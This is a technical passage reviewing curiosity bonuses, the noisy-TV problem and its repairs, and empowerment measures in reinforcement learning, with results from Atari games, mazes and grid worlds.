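| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
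| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best earlier average was 3,700. The RND agents trained on about 2 billion frames, roughly 20 times as many as the pseudo-count agent needed for its best run of 6,600, so RND's higher score partly reflects more training. The agent with the forward-model bonus scored only 400 because it got stuck in a noise trap, moving back and forth between two rooms.

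Even without rewards for game points, RND agents found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. With those rewards, the best agent often found 22 rooms, and in a longer experiment one run visited all 24 and scored 17,500. But the agents rarely finished the level. It has six locked doors and four keys, each of which works only once. The last two doors block the way to the final room, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut. Opening those doors earns points immediately, and the bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for the lost points.

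Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations like these continue to produce a bonus because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

### Where Montezuma's Revenge stands now

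The highest recent scores come from a method that uses RND's error without giving it to any agent as a reward. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, argue that training a policy to pursue a bonus that keeps changing wastes experience. Their program runs many copies of the game at once, taking mostly random actions. At short intervals it finds the surviving copy with the most points, using the RND error to break ties. Copies in which the player has died then continue from one of that copy's saved states. A neural network later learns from the best routes, starting near the end of each route and gradually moving backwards.

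The resulting policies averaged 196,312 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, more than four times Go-Explore's average without game-specific information, and the best training run reached 263,111. Go-Explore still scored higher when it had game-specific information. MEME, the successor to Agent57 and one of the strongest agents that learn from a bonus, scored 9,429. The search failed when Mhammedi and Cohan removed the RND error from the selection, so exploration still depends on it. The method must restore saved states while it explores, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical with a physical robot.

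Agents that learn from a single copy of the game, without restoring saved states, are far behind. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents an agent that learns skills for moving between distant parts of a game and then chooses among them. Like the curiosity module, it uses features that help predict its own actions, so a countdown timer, for example, does not count as progress. It outscored the other agents in the paper's comparison on *Montezuma's Revenge* but did not beat the human score.

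### When the bonus fades

The bonus for the lamp disappears because the button always has the same effect and the model can learn it. More generally, a forward model's error falls towards zero if the agent's observations and actions determine what happens next, the model can represent the rule, and training on enough data finds it.

If the button instead turns the lamp on or off at random, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 at every press. With γ = 0.99, pressing the button forever earns a discounted total of 25 units of bonus, while the predictable lamp earns at most a third of a unit. Burda and colleagues point out that when the bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome, an agent with a perfect model still earns an average bonus equal to the outcome's entropy. For the random lamp, that is 1 bit per press.

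An agent can get stuck chasing prediction errors even when the world isn't random. If someone in another room controls a lamp, a model with no information about the switch may be unable to predict when the lamp will change. A model that is too small or trains badly can also keep making errors about something regular. Burda and colleagues found no agents stuck this way in the games they tested in their large-scale study, so they added a television to a maze to show the problem.

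RND's bonus fades for the random lamp because its only two states soon become familiar. It may not fade for a screen of white noise that never shows the same image twice. Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that RND can keep treating random observations as new.

Designers also influence how fast the bonus fades. Some methods, including RND, rescale the bonus as it shrinks. Designers can also limit how much data the predictor trains on. When Burda and colleagues increased the number of parallel games in the RND study from 32 to 1,024, they kept the predictor's training batches the same size so that the bonus would not fade faster. The policy then had more experience to learn from before the bonus disappeared, and the average score at the end of training rose to 10,070.

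## Why curious agents get stuck on noise, and the repairs

A fair coin traps an agent that seeks prediction errors in the same way as the lamp that switches at random. Suppose that heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and that the agent's model forecasts a value p between them. Averaged over many tosses, the squared error is:

error = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

A model that initially gives a 50/50 event a probability of p = 0.9 has an average squared error of 0.41, of which 0.25 comes from the event's randomness and 0.16 from the model's wrong estimate. As the model learns, p moves towards 0.5 and the 0.16 disappears, but the 0.25 remains, so the agent keeps receiving a curiosity bonus.

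The formula separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data would remove, which here is the distance between p and 0.5. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data can't remove, which here is the 0.25. A prediction-error bonus rewards both, so the agent may keep returning to a source of randomness that it can never learn to predict. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about a curious agent in front of a television that shows static. More random sources give larger bonuses. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten earns the agent a bonus of only 0.09 per toss once the model knows its odds, so an agent with both coins would end up tossing the fair one.

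A repair has to remove the 0.25 from the bonus and leave the rest. This is hard because the agent sees only the total error and doesn't know in advance which part will last.

### A television in a maze

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment. They built a maze of nine rooms, started the agent in the room farthest from the goal, and gave a reward of 1 only at the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stay still. Without a bonus, it never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

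In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) measured how much noise hurts curious agents in mazes that changed every episode. Each agent had two minutes to reach a goal as often as it could, earning 10 points each time. Random pictures filled the lower right quarter of its view. One agent had no curiosity bonus, and another had a bonus from the intrinsic curiosity module.

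A third agent used a new repair, the reachability bonus. A neural network estimates whether the agent could get from an earlier observation to the current one within a few steps. The agent earns the bonus only if the current observation is far from those stored in memory during the episode. Changing the channel takes a single step, so it should earn no bonus. The table shows the average points over 30 runs.

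| Television | No bonus | Curiosity module | Reachability bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 11.2 | 40.5 |
| New static at every step | 8.7 | 6.0 | 26.0 |
| New static when the agent presses a button | 6.1 | 5.7 | 12.5 |
| Button shows one of 3 pictures at random | 6.5 | 3.8 | 20.5 |
| Button shows one of 30 pictures at random | 6.3 | 4.9 | 16.8 |

The curiosity module helped slightly without a television, by less than the spread between runs, and did worse than no bonus in every version with a television. The reachability agent scored highest throughout but lost more than a third of its points in each of those versions. Some of that loss had nothing to do with curiosity. An agent rewarded for covering ground, measured from its true position on the map, also fell from 54.3 points to about 36, probably because the pictures hid part of the maze.

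Curious agents can get stuck even without a television. In these mazes, the agent with the curiosity module learned to fire its gun until it ran out of ammunition. When Savinov and colleagues removed the task reward, this agent covered less than half as much ground as an agent with no bonus. Removing the gun barely helped. They suspect that the agent then stayed close to walls with varied textures, where each movement changes the view most. The walls are not random, so the agent was stuck on something its model merely predicted badly.

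The version of *Montezuma's Revenge* that researchers use for testing adds noise by sometimes repeating the player's previous action at random. At the edge of a room, no model can predict with certainty whether one more step will carry the character across. Burda and colleagues' forward-model agent moved back and forth between two rooms, which they attributed to this uncertainty.

### Features tied to the agent's actions

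The curiosity module filters out noise by using features that help identify the agent's own actions. This stops working when the agent holds a TV's remote control. If pressing a button changes the picture, the new picture is the best evidence that the agent pressed it, so training encourages the features to encode the picture. The forward model can then predict that a new picture will appear, but not which one.

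*How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) identified a natural case of this problem in the Atari game *Bank Heist*. The player drives through a maze robbing banks, which move to random places each time the car leaves the maze and comes back. An agent trained only on the curiosity module's bonus drove in and out of the maze over and over, dropping dynamite, because its model could not predict the explosions or the banks' new positions.

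### Random network distillation

The bonus from random network distillation (RND) fades for a coin or a television with 30 channels, because every picture soon becomes familiar. On a screen of static, almost every picture is new, since even 200 black-or-white pixels can form about 10⁶⁰ pictures. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that RND explored small grids of rooms well, but poorly when one action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. RND also failed in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* when a button replaced the screen with random photographs. They suggest that RND breaks down when the source of noise can produce a large number of new states.

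### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed a more direct repair, the aleatoric mapping agent. Its network makes two forecasts for each pixel, the expected value μ and the variance v, which measures how far the pixel is likely to stray from μ. If x is the value that actually appears, the pixel contributes this much to the bonus:

(x − μ)² − ηv

The weight η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract from the error. For a fair coin the network learns μ = 0.5 and v = 0.25, so with η = 1 the error and the predicted noise cancel and the bonus is zero. Before the network has learned the odds, the error is larger than the noise, so the agent still has a reason to toss the coin.

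The network needs a reason not to predict enormous noise everywhere, which would excuse all its errors. It trains to minimize:

(x − μ)²/v + λ ln v

The first part falls as v grows, and the second part rises. For the coin, the sum is smallest at v = 0.25/λ, so λ = 1 gives the correct noise estimate, λ = 0.1 gives an estimate ten times too high, and λ = 10 gives a tenth of the correct value.

The repair works only with the right λ. In the grid of rooms, the agent with λ = 0.1 visited 100 new states without the television and 92 with it, while the agent with λ = 1 visited 85 without it and 5 with it. Setting λ to 0.1 should overstate the noise, and the program compensated by raising negative bonuses to zero. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent with λ = 10 went farthest without a television, reaching 1,092, but only 451 with one. With λ = 1, the distances were 616 without a television and 715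 with one. A designer who doesn't know whether an environment contains a noisy television therefore can't tell which setting to choose.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that noise estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, the ones a curious agent looks for. When they added noise estimates to the curiosity module's features, the agent no longer fell into the trap in *Bank Heist*. A version that worked on pixels also escaped the noise but did not play the game as intended. It learned that the police never chase a player who robs no banks, and it explored the maze in very long episodes.

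### Information gain and disagreement

Information gain avoids the subtraction because it measures the change in the agent's beliefs. The agent starts with a probability for each way the world might work, updates these probabilities after each observation, and earns a bonus for the size of the change:

bonus = Σ p_new log₂(p_new / p_old)

The sum runs over all possible worlds. Suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads, with equal odds. Tails proves that it is fair and earns 1 bit. Heads raises the odds that it has two heads to 2 to 1 and earns about 0.08 bits. The first toss earns 0.31 bits on average, and the expected total over all tosses is 1 bit, because the agent started with only 1 bit of uncertainty. Once it knows the coin is fair, further tosses earn nothing.

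The calculation needs a probability for every possible world, which is infeasible for large neural networks, so designers approximate it. One approximation trains several forward models from different starting points and rewards the agent for the variance of their predictions. If five models forecast 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for the coin, the bonus is 0.02. After enough tosses they all forecast about 0.5, and the bonus disappears even though none of them can predict an individual toss.

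The models' predictions converge only after they have trained on enough of the noise. In tests by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, the disagreement bonus worked despite the television in the grid of rooms but not despite the random photographs in the video games, and it did considerably worse in *Super Mario Bros.* when random pixels replaced the photographs. Using several models also multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of models.

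### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's proposal to reward the model's improvement requires a way to measure it. Comparing the error on an observation before and after the model trains on it can show improvement even when there is nothing left to learn, because training on an observation tends to reduce the error on that same observation. Suppose a model correctly gives a fair coin a 0.5 probability of heads, and each toss moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the outcome. A toss of heads raises the prediction to 0.55, and the squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. Tails gives the same apparent improvement of 0.0475, so the model earns a bonus for every toss.

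Learning Progress Monitoring, the method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, uses a second network to avoid such accidents. The forward model updates at regular intervals. The second network learns how large the previous version's error usually was for each observation and action, and the bonus compares this with the current error:

bonus = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

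If the average error over the pixels halves, the bonus is ln 2, or about 0.69, and if the error stays the same, the bonus is zero, however large the error is. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proves that, for Gaussian noise, the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. Because this is only a lower bound, the bonus could still be large when the information gain is small, so the case for the method rests mainly on the experiments.

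The simplest experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. After a 0, the same picture always appeared again, and after a 1, a random picture of another digit appeared. The learning-progress bonus fell to zero for both within about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent's bonus took about 400 steps and favoured the random digits until then. A similarity bonus related to Savinov's reachability bonus, which measures novelty by the estimated number of steps between observations, never stopped favouring them.

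In a maze with 2,176 positions, the similarity bonus did best without noise, reaching 1,276 positions. Learning Progress Monitoring did best in both noisy versions, reaching 1,434 positions with a wall of static in the middle room and 1,340 with a button that showed random photographs. A third experiment removed the usual reward from a task of driving a car on a hill. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and showed random numbers instead of its position and speed. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds each agent reached, averaged over five runs.

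| Bonus | No noise | Noise button | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Similarity in number of steps | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error in action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced exploration the least for Learning Progress Monitoring, but three of the other methods explored more than it did without noise. In the noisy version, its lead over disagreement was smaller than the spread between its own runs. It had the best results on four of six Atari games, tested with and without a noise button. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. Its bonus in that game declined as the agent finished exploring the areas it could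 reach, then jumped when the agent entered a new region.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) starts from the model's improvement on everything it has seen so far. For each observation, the improvements over training add up to the first error minus the last. If the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and then to 0.1, for example, the improvements of 0.2 and 0.1 add up to 0.3. The reward for each visit should therefore be the current error minus the error that will remain when training ends. A second network, the critic, estimates the remaining error from the errors the model makes just after each update.

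In this framework, Schmidhuber's first bonus assumes that the remaining error is zero, and his second estimates it from a single noisy measurement. Bhaskara and Wang tested all three bonuses on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agents started on the edge of the random half and moved for 35,000 steps. The table shows their models' final prediction error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

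| Bonus | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, applied to the patterns | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 |
| None, random moves | 2.35 |
| RND, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 |

Four of the bonuses did worse than moving at random. RND was among the worst methods when it received the patterns as input and slightly better than random when it received the agent's position, so its resistance to noise depends on which input the designer chooses. Curiosity-Critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true value after 400 steps. In the last 5,000 steps, its agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for an agent moving at random and 95% for an agent given the true noise level.

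Random movement does well on a small open grid, and Bhaskara and Wang did not test their method on games or compare it with disagreement. Methods that reward progress also run the opposite risk to the noisy television, because the agent may abandon a pattern it could learn. If the model learns the pattern very slowly, its errors start large and shrink little at first, just as they do with noise, so the agent may leave before the progress begins.

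### An alarm and a lively display

Even an agent with perfect knowledge of the odds can choose noise over information if its bonus rewards the wrong thing. Viteri and colleagues prove this with a machine that has an alarm as well as their display of digits and random colours. The alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays dark. Play leaves the display running, and every second step it shows a random colour and a digit, 0 or 1, that the agent sets with its buttons. On the other steps, in either mode, the agent can hear whether the alarm is ringing. The agent knows from the start how the display works, so watching it teaches the agent nothing.

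Viteri and colleagues compare ways of acting by asking whether the records from one could be used to simulate the records from another. An agent that inspected can simulate the records of one that played. It tosses coins for the colours, works out the digits from the buttons the other agent would have pressed, and copies its own record of the alarm. An agent that played can't simulate the answer from the inspection, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent. The agent has to guess, and in some possible worlds it will be wrong at least half the time. Playing is therefore strictly worse than inspecting as exploration.

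Three common bonuses nevertheless favour it:

- **Visit counts.** The bonus is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already seen the same observation. After an inspection almost every observation is the same zero, and 10,000 steps earn roughly 200. An agent that plays and holds down the button for 1 spreads its visits over more observations and earns roughly 340. For every horizon of 64 steps or more, all the optimal policies skip the inspection.
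- **Surprise.** The first observation carries 2 bits of surprise on average in either mode. After that, the running display keeps adding surprise and the dark display adds none. At every discount factor between 0 and 1, the optimal policies are exactly those that skip the inspection.
- **Empowerment.** A dark display offers no control, so here too the optimal policies are exactly those that skip the inspection, both for the long-run average and at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

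Information gain favours the inspection at every finite horizon and every discount factor below 1, and so does the Brier gain, which sums squared changes in the probabilities instead of using logarithms. Both give every policy the same total if the agent adds up its bonuses for ever without discounting. Viteri and colleagues give the alarm an even chance of never ringing and make each longer delay half as likely as the one before. With those odds, every policy eventually collects 2 bits, because an agent that plays becomes ever more certain as it listens, and inspecting only provides the information sooner.

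How a bonus measures changes in belief also matters. In a second example, there are four unknown yes-or-no facts. One action reveals all four at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Information gain gives 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second. A bonus that adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities gives 1.875 for learning all four facts together, but 1 for each fact learned separately, or 3 in total. This bonus passes the test with the alarm, but here it favours the agent that learns less.

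Viteri and colleagues also prove that if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability, the undiscounted totals of information gain and Brier gain rise whenever a policy explores strictly better. This guarantee doesn't cover the alarm, which has infinitely many possible delays. They construct a score that works for any set of worlds by directly measuring how well an agent's records can stand in for others, but prove that no general program can calculate it.

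These results describe the best policies for each bonus, which a learning agent may not find. The environment also makes the first choice permanent, so an agent that chooses the display can never recover the answer. In a game, an agent can usually come back for an answer it missed, and a noisy television wastes its time only while it watches. The failure comes from the bonuses themselves, so better training would not remove it.

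### People and the noisy television

People show some of the same attraction. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 63 people moved through 61 linked images by choosing one of three buttons under each image. Their task was to reach a goal five times, and three of the images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Fifty others formed a random region, in which two of the three buttons led to another random image and the third led straight back to the main path. Two of the goals were almost impossible to reach, although the participants didn't know this, so everyone was expected to find the same goal. That goal was worth 2 francs to some participants, 3 to others and 4 to the rest.

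Before participants found a goal, they learned to avoid dead ends but spent more and more time in the random region. Afterwards, those who had found the 2-franc goal had a reason to keep looking for a better one, and they searched the longest. Their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds, although they had nothing more to learn in the random region. Some participants who had found the 4-franc goal also went back to the random region, even though they had no more money to gain.

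Confusion about the layout does not explain this well. When the participants drew the connections from memory, at least three quarters of them correctly drew any given link on the path from the dead ends to the last image before the goals, and 30 of the 57 included in the analysis drew the whole path correctly. When Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted learning agents with different bonuses to the participants' choices, an agent that sought novelty matched people better than agents that sought surprise or information gain. An ideal seeker of information gain would have lost interest in the random region.

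*Beyond Noisy-TVs* took its idea from a 2021 experiment that suggested the opposite, in which people did track their own learning progress. Unlike static, the random region of the Swiss task showed distinct pictures, and as far as participants knew, any of them could have led to a better goal. This difference may matter, because participants who kept searching were partly hoping for more money, not only seeking novelty.

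## How empowerment is defined and estimated

An empowerment bonus avoids the noisy-TV problem without an added fix because it rewards the agent for being in states where its own actions determine what it will observe.

### The definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a single way to score situations that would work for any animal or robot, whatever its task, and they noticed that many familiar goals amount to having more options. High status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money gives a person more things to do, and good Othello players try to keep many moves open.

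To turn this into a number, they treated the path from an agent's actions to its sensors as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of n actions, and receives it by looking at what its sensors show after the last one. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

A₁ to Aₙ are the actions and Sₙ is the observation that follows them. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over action sequences. Empowerment is the largest average number of bits that the final observation can provide about which sequence the agent picked.

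An agent that can reliably bring about either of two observations, and no others, has 1 bit of empowerment, whether it has two actions or a hundred.

Because empowerment is a maximum over action distributions, it depends on the agent's situation and not on its habits. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. An agent that always stands still in the middle of a hall has the same empowerment there as one that always runs through it.

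### A grid and a box

Klyubin and colleagues illustrated the measure with an infinite grid of square cells. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and its sensor shows its position. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. Every move succeeds, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable cells, which is 2.32 bits for one step, 3.70 for two and 5.93 for five. There are 3,125 sequences of five actions, but sequences that end in the same cell count as one option.

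They then put a box in one cell. The table shows the range of five-step empowerment, in bits, over the cells of the grid.

| What the agent sees | Box that never moves | Box the agent can push |
|---|---|---|
| Its own position | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 |
| Its own position and the box's | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 to 7.79 |

A fixed box blocks some paths, so an agent near it can reach as few as 58 cells. A box that the agent can push and see adds options, because the same final cell counts once for each place the box can end up. The highest figure, 7.79 bits, corresponds to about 220 combinations of positions, roughly the number of cells an agent without a box could reach in ten steps. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the box adds nothing, because the agent's sensor shows only its own position.

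The box also doesn't change the empowerment of an agent more than five cells away, because no five-step sequence reaches the box. The number of steps, which researchers call the horizon, therefore limits what the measure can detect.

### Death and other endings

To model a predator, Klyubin and colleagues suggest assuming that once it has eaten the agent, all the agent's actions have the same effect. Empowerment then drops to zero, its minimum, so death has the lowest possible value even without an explicit penalty.

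This result depends on how the designer models the ending, which lowers empowerment only if the model treats it as a dead end. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example where an ending raises empowerment. A simulated taxi picks up a passenger on a small grid and takes them to a destination. Delivering the passenger ends the episode, and the simulator puts the taxi back in the centre with a new passenger. Because the calculation includes this jump, a taxi with a passenger has more empowerment near the destination, where it has one more way to change what happens next.

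### Noise and televisions

Noise lowers empowerment because it makes the agent's action harder to infer from the observation that follows. If an agent chooses between two doors but ends up behind the wrong one 10% of the time, its empowerment is 0.53 bits. If it ends up behind the wrong door half the time, its empowerment is zero.

A television that switches channels at random gives the agent no empowerment, however many channels it has, because the agent can't control it. A remote control with a separate button for each of 1,000 channels gives almost 10 bits in a single press, more than the agent gets from five steps in the open grid. A button that switches to a random channel, the kind on which the curiosity module failed, gives about 1 bit, because the agent controls only whether the picture changes.

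Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, estimated empowerment in an environment made of images of two handwritten digits. The agent could raise or lower either digit by one, or leave both unchanged, and the program then picked a random handwriting sample for each digit. There were 3.6 billion possible images but only 100 pairs of digits. The agent learned to control the digits and ignore the handwriting, and with ten actions it reached an empowerment of 6.6 bits, equivalent to choosing freely among about 99 states.

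### Exact calculation in small worlds

When the number of action sequences is small, a program can find the maximum with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, named after Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto, who both published on the problem in 1972. The program must know how likely each outcome is after each sequence. Jung and colleagues describe the procedure, which in bits goes as follows:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
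2. Calculate how likely each outcome is overall, p(s′), if the agent picks sequences with these probabilities.
3. Give each sequence a a score for how much its outcomes differ from the overall pattern: d = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)].
4. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average score stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

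In one example, 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses all actions with equal probability, each of the 99 scores 0.0145 bits, the last scores 6.64 bits, and the average is only 0.08 bits. After one update, the last action has a probability of one half and the others share the rest. Every action then scores 1 bit, the correct value for an agent that can reach two distinct states. One update is enough when outcomes are certain, as they are here, but noisy outcomes can require many.

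The example also shows why the definition includes a maximum. An agent that acts at random almost never uses its hundredth action, so its behaviour suggests that it has hardly any control. The difference between the random value and the maximum grows with the horizon. In a small world with a dead end, Jung and colleagues compared empowerment with the mutual information for equally probable action sequences, starting from a state where the agent has two distinct choices. With sequences of five actions, the mutual information was equivalent to only 1.14 distinct outcomes, because many of the 32 sequences ended in the dead end, while empowerment stayed equivalent to two.

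The computation grows very quickly with the number of steps. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 9.8 million sequences of ten. The work in Jung and colleagues' version grows with the square of the number of sequences, so going from five steps to ten multiplies it by almost 10 million. Images are also an obstacle, because the program would have to list every picture that could appear.

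### Guessing the actions from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid listing the outcomes by training a neural network to guess what the agent did. They start from the formula for mutual information, applied to the actions A and the outcome S′:

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A|S′)

The program chooses the actions, so it can compute the first term. The second term depends on the probability of each action sequence given the starting state and the outcome, p(a|s,s′), which is unknown. The program trains a decoder, q(a|s,s′), to estimate this probability from recorded experience.

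A decoder can't do better on average than the true probabilities. The average of −log₂ q is at least H(A|S′), and the excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is never negative. Replacing the unknown term with the decoder's average therefore gives a figure that is never too high:

I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a|s,s′)

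In the example with two doors, the decoder predicts which door the agent chose from the door it ended up behind. If it assigns the matching door the correct probability of 0.9, the bound equals the true value, 0.53 bits. A decoder that has not finished learning and assigns 0.7 gives 0.36 bits, and an overconfident one that assigns 0.99 gives 0.32 bits. A low figure can therefore mean that the agent has little control or that the decoder is poor.

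The decoder is an inverse model, like the networks that produce features for the curiosity module and E3B. Those methods use the inverse model's predictions only to learn features, whereas here the accuracy of the decoder's predictions is part of the bonus.

Training alternates between teaching the decoder from past starts, outcomes and actions, and shifting probability towards action sequences that the decoder identifies well. Another output learns to estimate the empowerment of each state directly. Mohamed and Rezende compared these estimates, which the network made from images of the rooms alone, with exact values in worlds of up to 400 states, with a horizon of five steps. The estimates and the exact values were highest in the same places, and in a world with two rooms the estimates accounted for 90% of the variation in the exact values. This test covers only worlds small enough for an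 exact calculation.

The distribution over action sequences that gives the maximum is used only to score a state. To act on the scores, the agent needs a second policy that uses empowerment as its reward and moves the agent towards states with high empowerment.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, report that estimates based on such bounds need a lot of data and often make training unstable. In their tests, the estimates approached the true values in simple systems but not in more complicated ones. They propose a formula instead. Neural networks translate actions and observations into a form where the outcome is roughly a weighted sum of the actions plus bell-shaped noise, and the capacity of such a channel is easy to calculate. For a single control, it is:

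½ log₂ (1 + signal variance / noise variance)

A control gives 1 bit if its effect has three times the variance of the noise, and 2 bits if it has 15 times the variance. This method needs no decoder, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the translation.

### Plans that react to what happens

The original definition is open-loop: the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions and carries it out without observing the results along the way. Gregor and colleagues built a grid that shows how misleading this can be. A safe corridor leads to an open square where the cells alternate, like a checkerboard, between allowing only left and right moves and allowing only up and down moves. Any wrong move sends the agent to a corner where it stays stuck for a long time. Valid moves also sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't observe its position soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on.

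Open-loop empowerment is very low in the square and falls as the sequences get longer, so an agent that seeks it would stay in the corridor. An agent that looks before each step can cross the square safely, and the number of places it can reach grows quadratically with the number of steps. In an ordinary four-room grid of 25 by 25 cells, where the environment repeatedly pushed agents in random directions, agents with 25-step plans fixed in advance had the equivalent of 4.7 reachable places, compared with 45.9 for agents that reacted at each step.

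Control is harder to measure when an agent reacts to what it observes, because its actions then also carry information about the world. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a dealer who stacks random cards on a table while a robot waves its hand left for each red card and right for each black one. After ten cards, anyone who examines the stack can work out all ten movements. The mutual information between the movements and the stack is 10 bits, although the robot never influenced a card.

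Directed information solves this problem by counting information in one direction only:

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

The closed-loop definition of empowerment measures, at each step, how much the actions so far help predict the new observation beyond what earlier observations already predict. A robot whose movements don't help predict the next card it sees scores zero. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Philippe Capdepuy proposed this definition in 2011.

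*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of empowerment that covers every state on the path, not only the last. It is never smaller than the original figure, because the plans it allows include blind sequences and the path includes the last state. In the open grid, all 3,125 five-step sequences produce different paths, so this version gives 11.6 bits where the original gives 5.93. Empowerment figures are comparable only if they use the same definition and horizon.

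### Learning skills by making them recognizable

Closed-loop plans are too numerous to list, so Gregor and colleagues had the agent learn a limited set of them. Each plan, which they call an option and later researchers usually call a skill, is a policy with a label. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a label at random.
2. The agent follows the policy for that label until it ends.
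3. A second network, which sees only the start and the final state, gives each label a probability.
4. The agent's bonus is log₂ q − log₂ p, where q is the probability that the network gave the correct label and p is the probability with which the program picked it.
5. The network learns the correct label, and the agent learns to earn more bonus.

With 30 equally likely labels, the agent earns 4.9 bits when the network guesses the correct label with certainty, and nothing when the guess is no better than chance. If the network gives the correct label a probability of only 1 in 300, the agent loses 3.3 bits. The average bonus is high only if the skills end in different places. In a grid where random pushes disturbed one step in five, the agent learned 30 skills that each went to a different area.

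The empowerment bonus discourages exploration. When the agent reaches a new state, the network has not yet learned which skill leads there, so it often guesses wrong and the agent receives a smaller bonus. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) describes the same problem and adds that the noisy bonus makes training unstable. A curiosity bonus encourages exploration because it is highest in new states.

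Gregor and colleagues had trouble getting the method to work with neural networks, and wrote a second version without labels, in which the network predicts the individual actions. The agent learned to pass through the narrow doors of a four-room grid and reached the equivalent of 403 end points in 25 steps. In a grid of only 36 cells with three blocks to push, it reached the equivalent of about 1,200 states. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) found that this version's bonus is biased, which prevents the agent from reaching maximum empowerment.

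Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, made the version with labels work on simulated robots. Their method, DIAYN, keeps all labels equally likely. The earlier method learned to pick successful skills more often, so only those skills got more training, and it soon used only a handful. DIAYN's network for guessing the label also uses every state along the way, not just the last one. The agent earns extra reward for acting as randomly as it can while its skill remains recognizable, which makes the skills more distinct.

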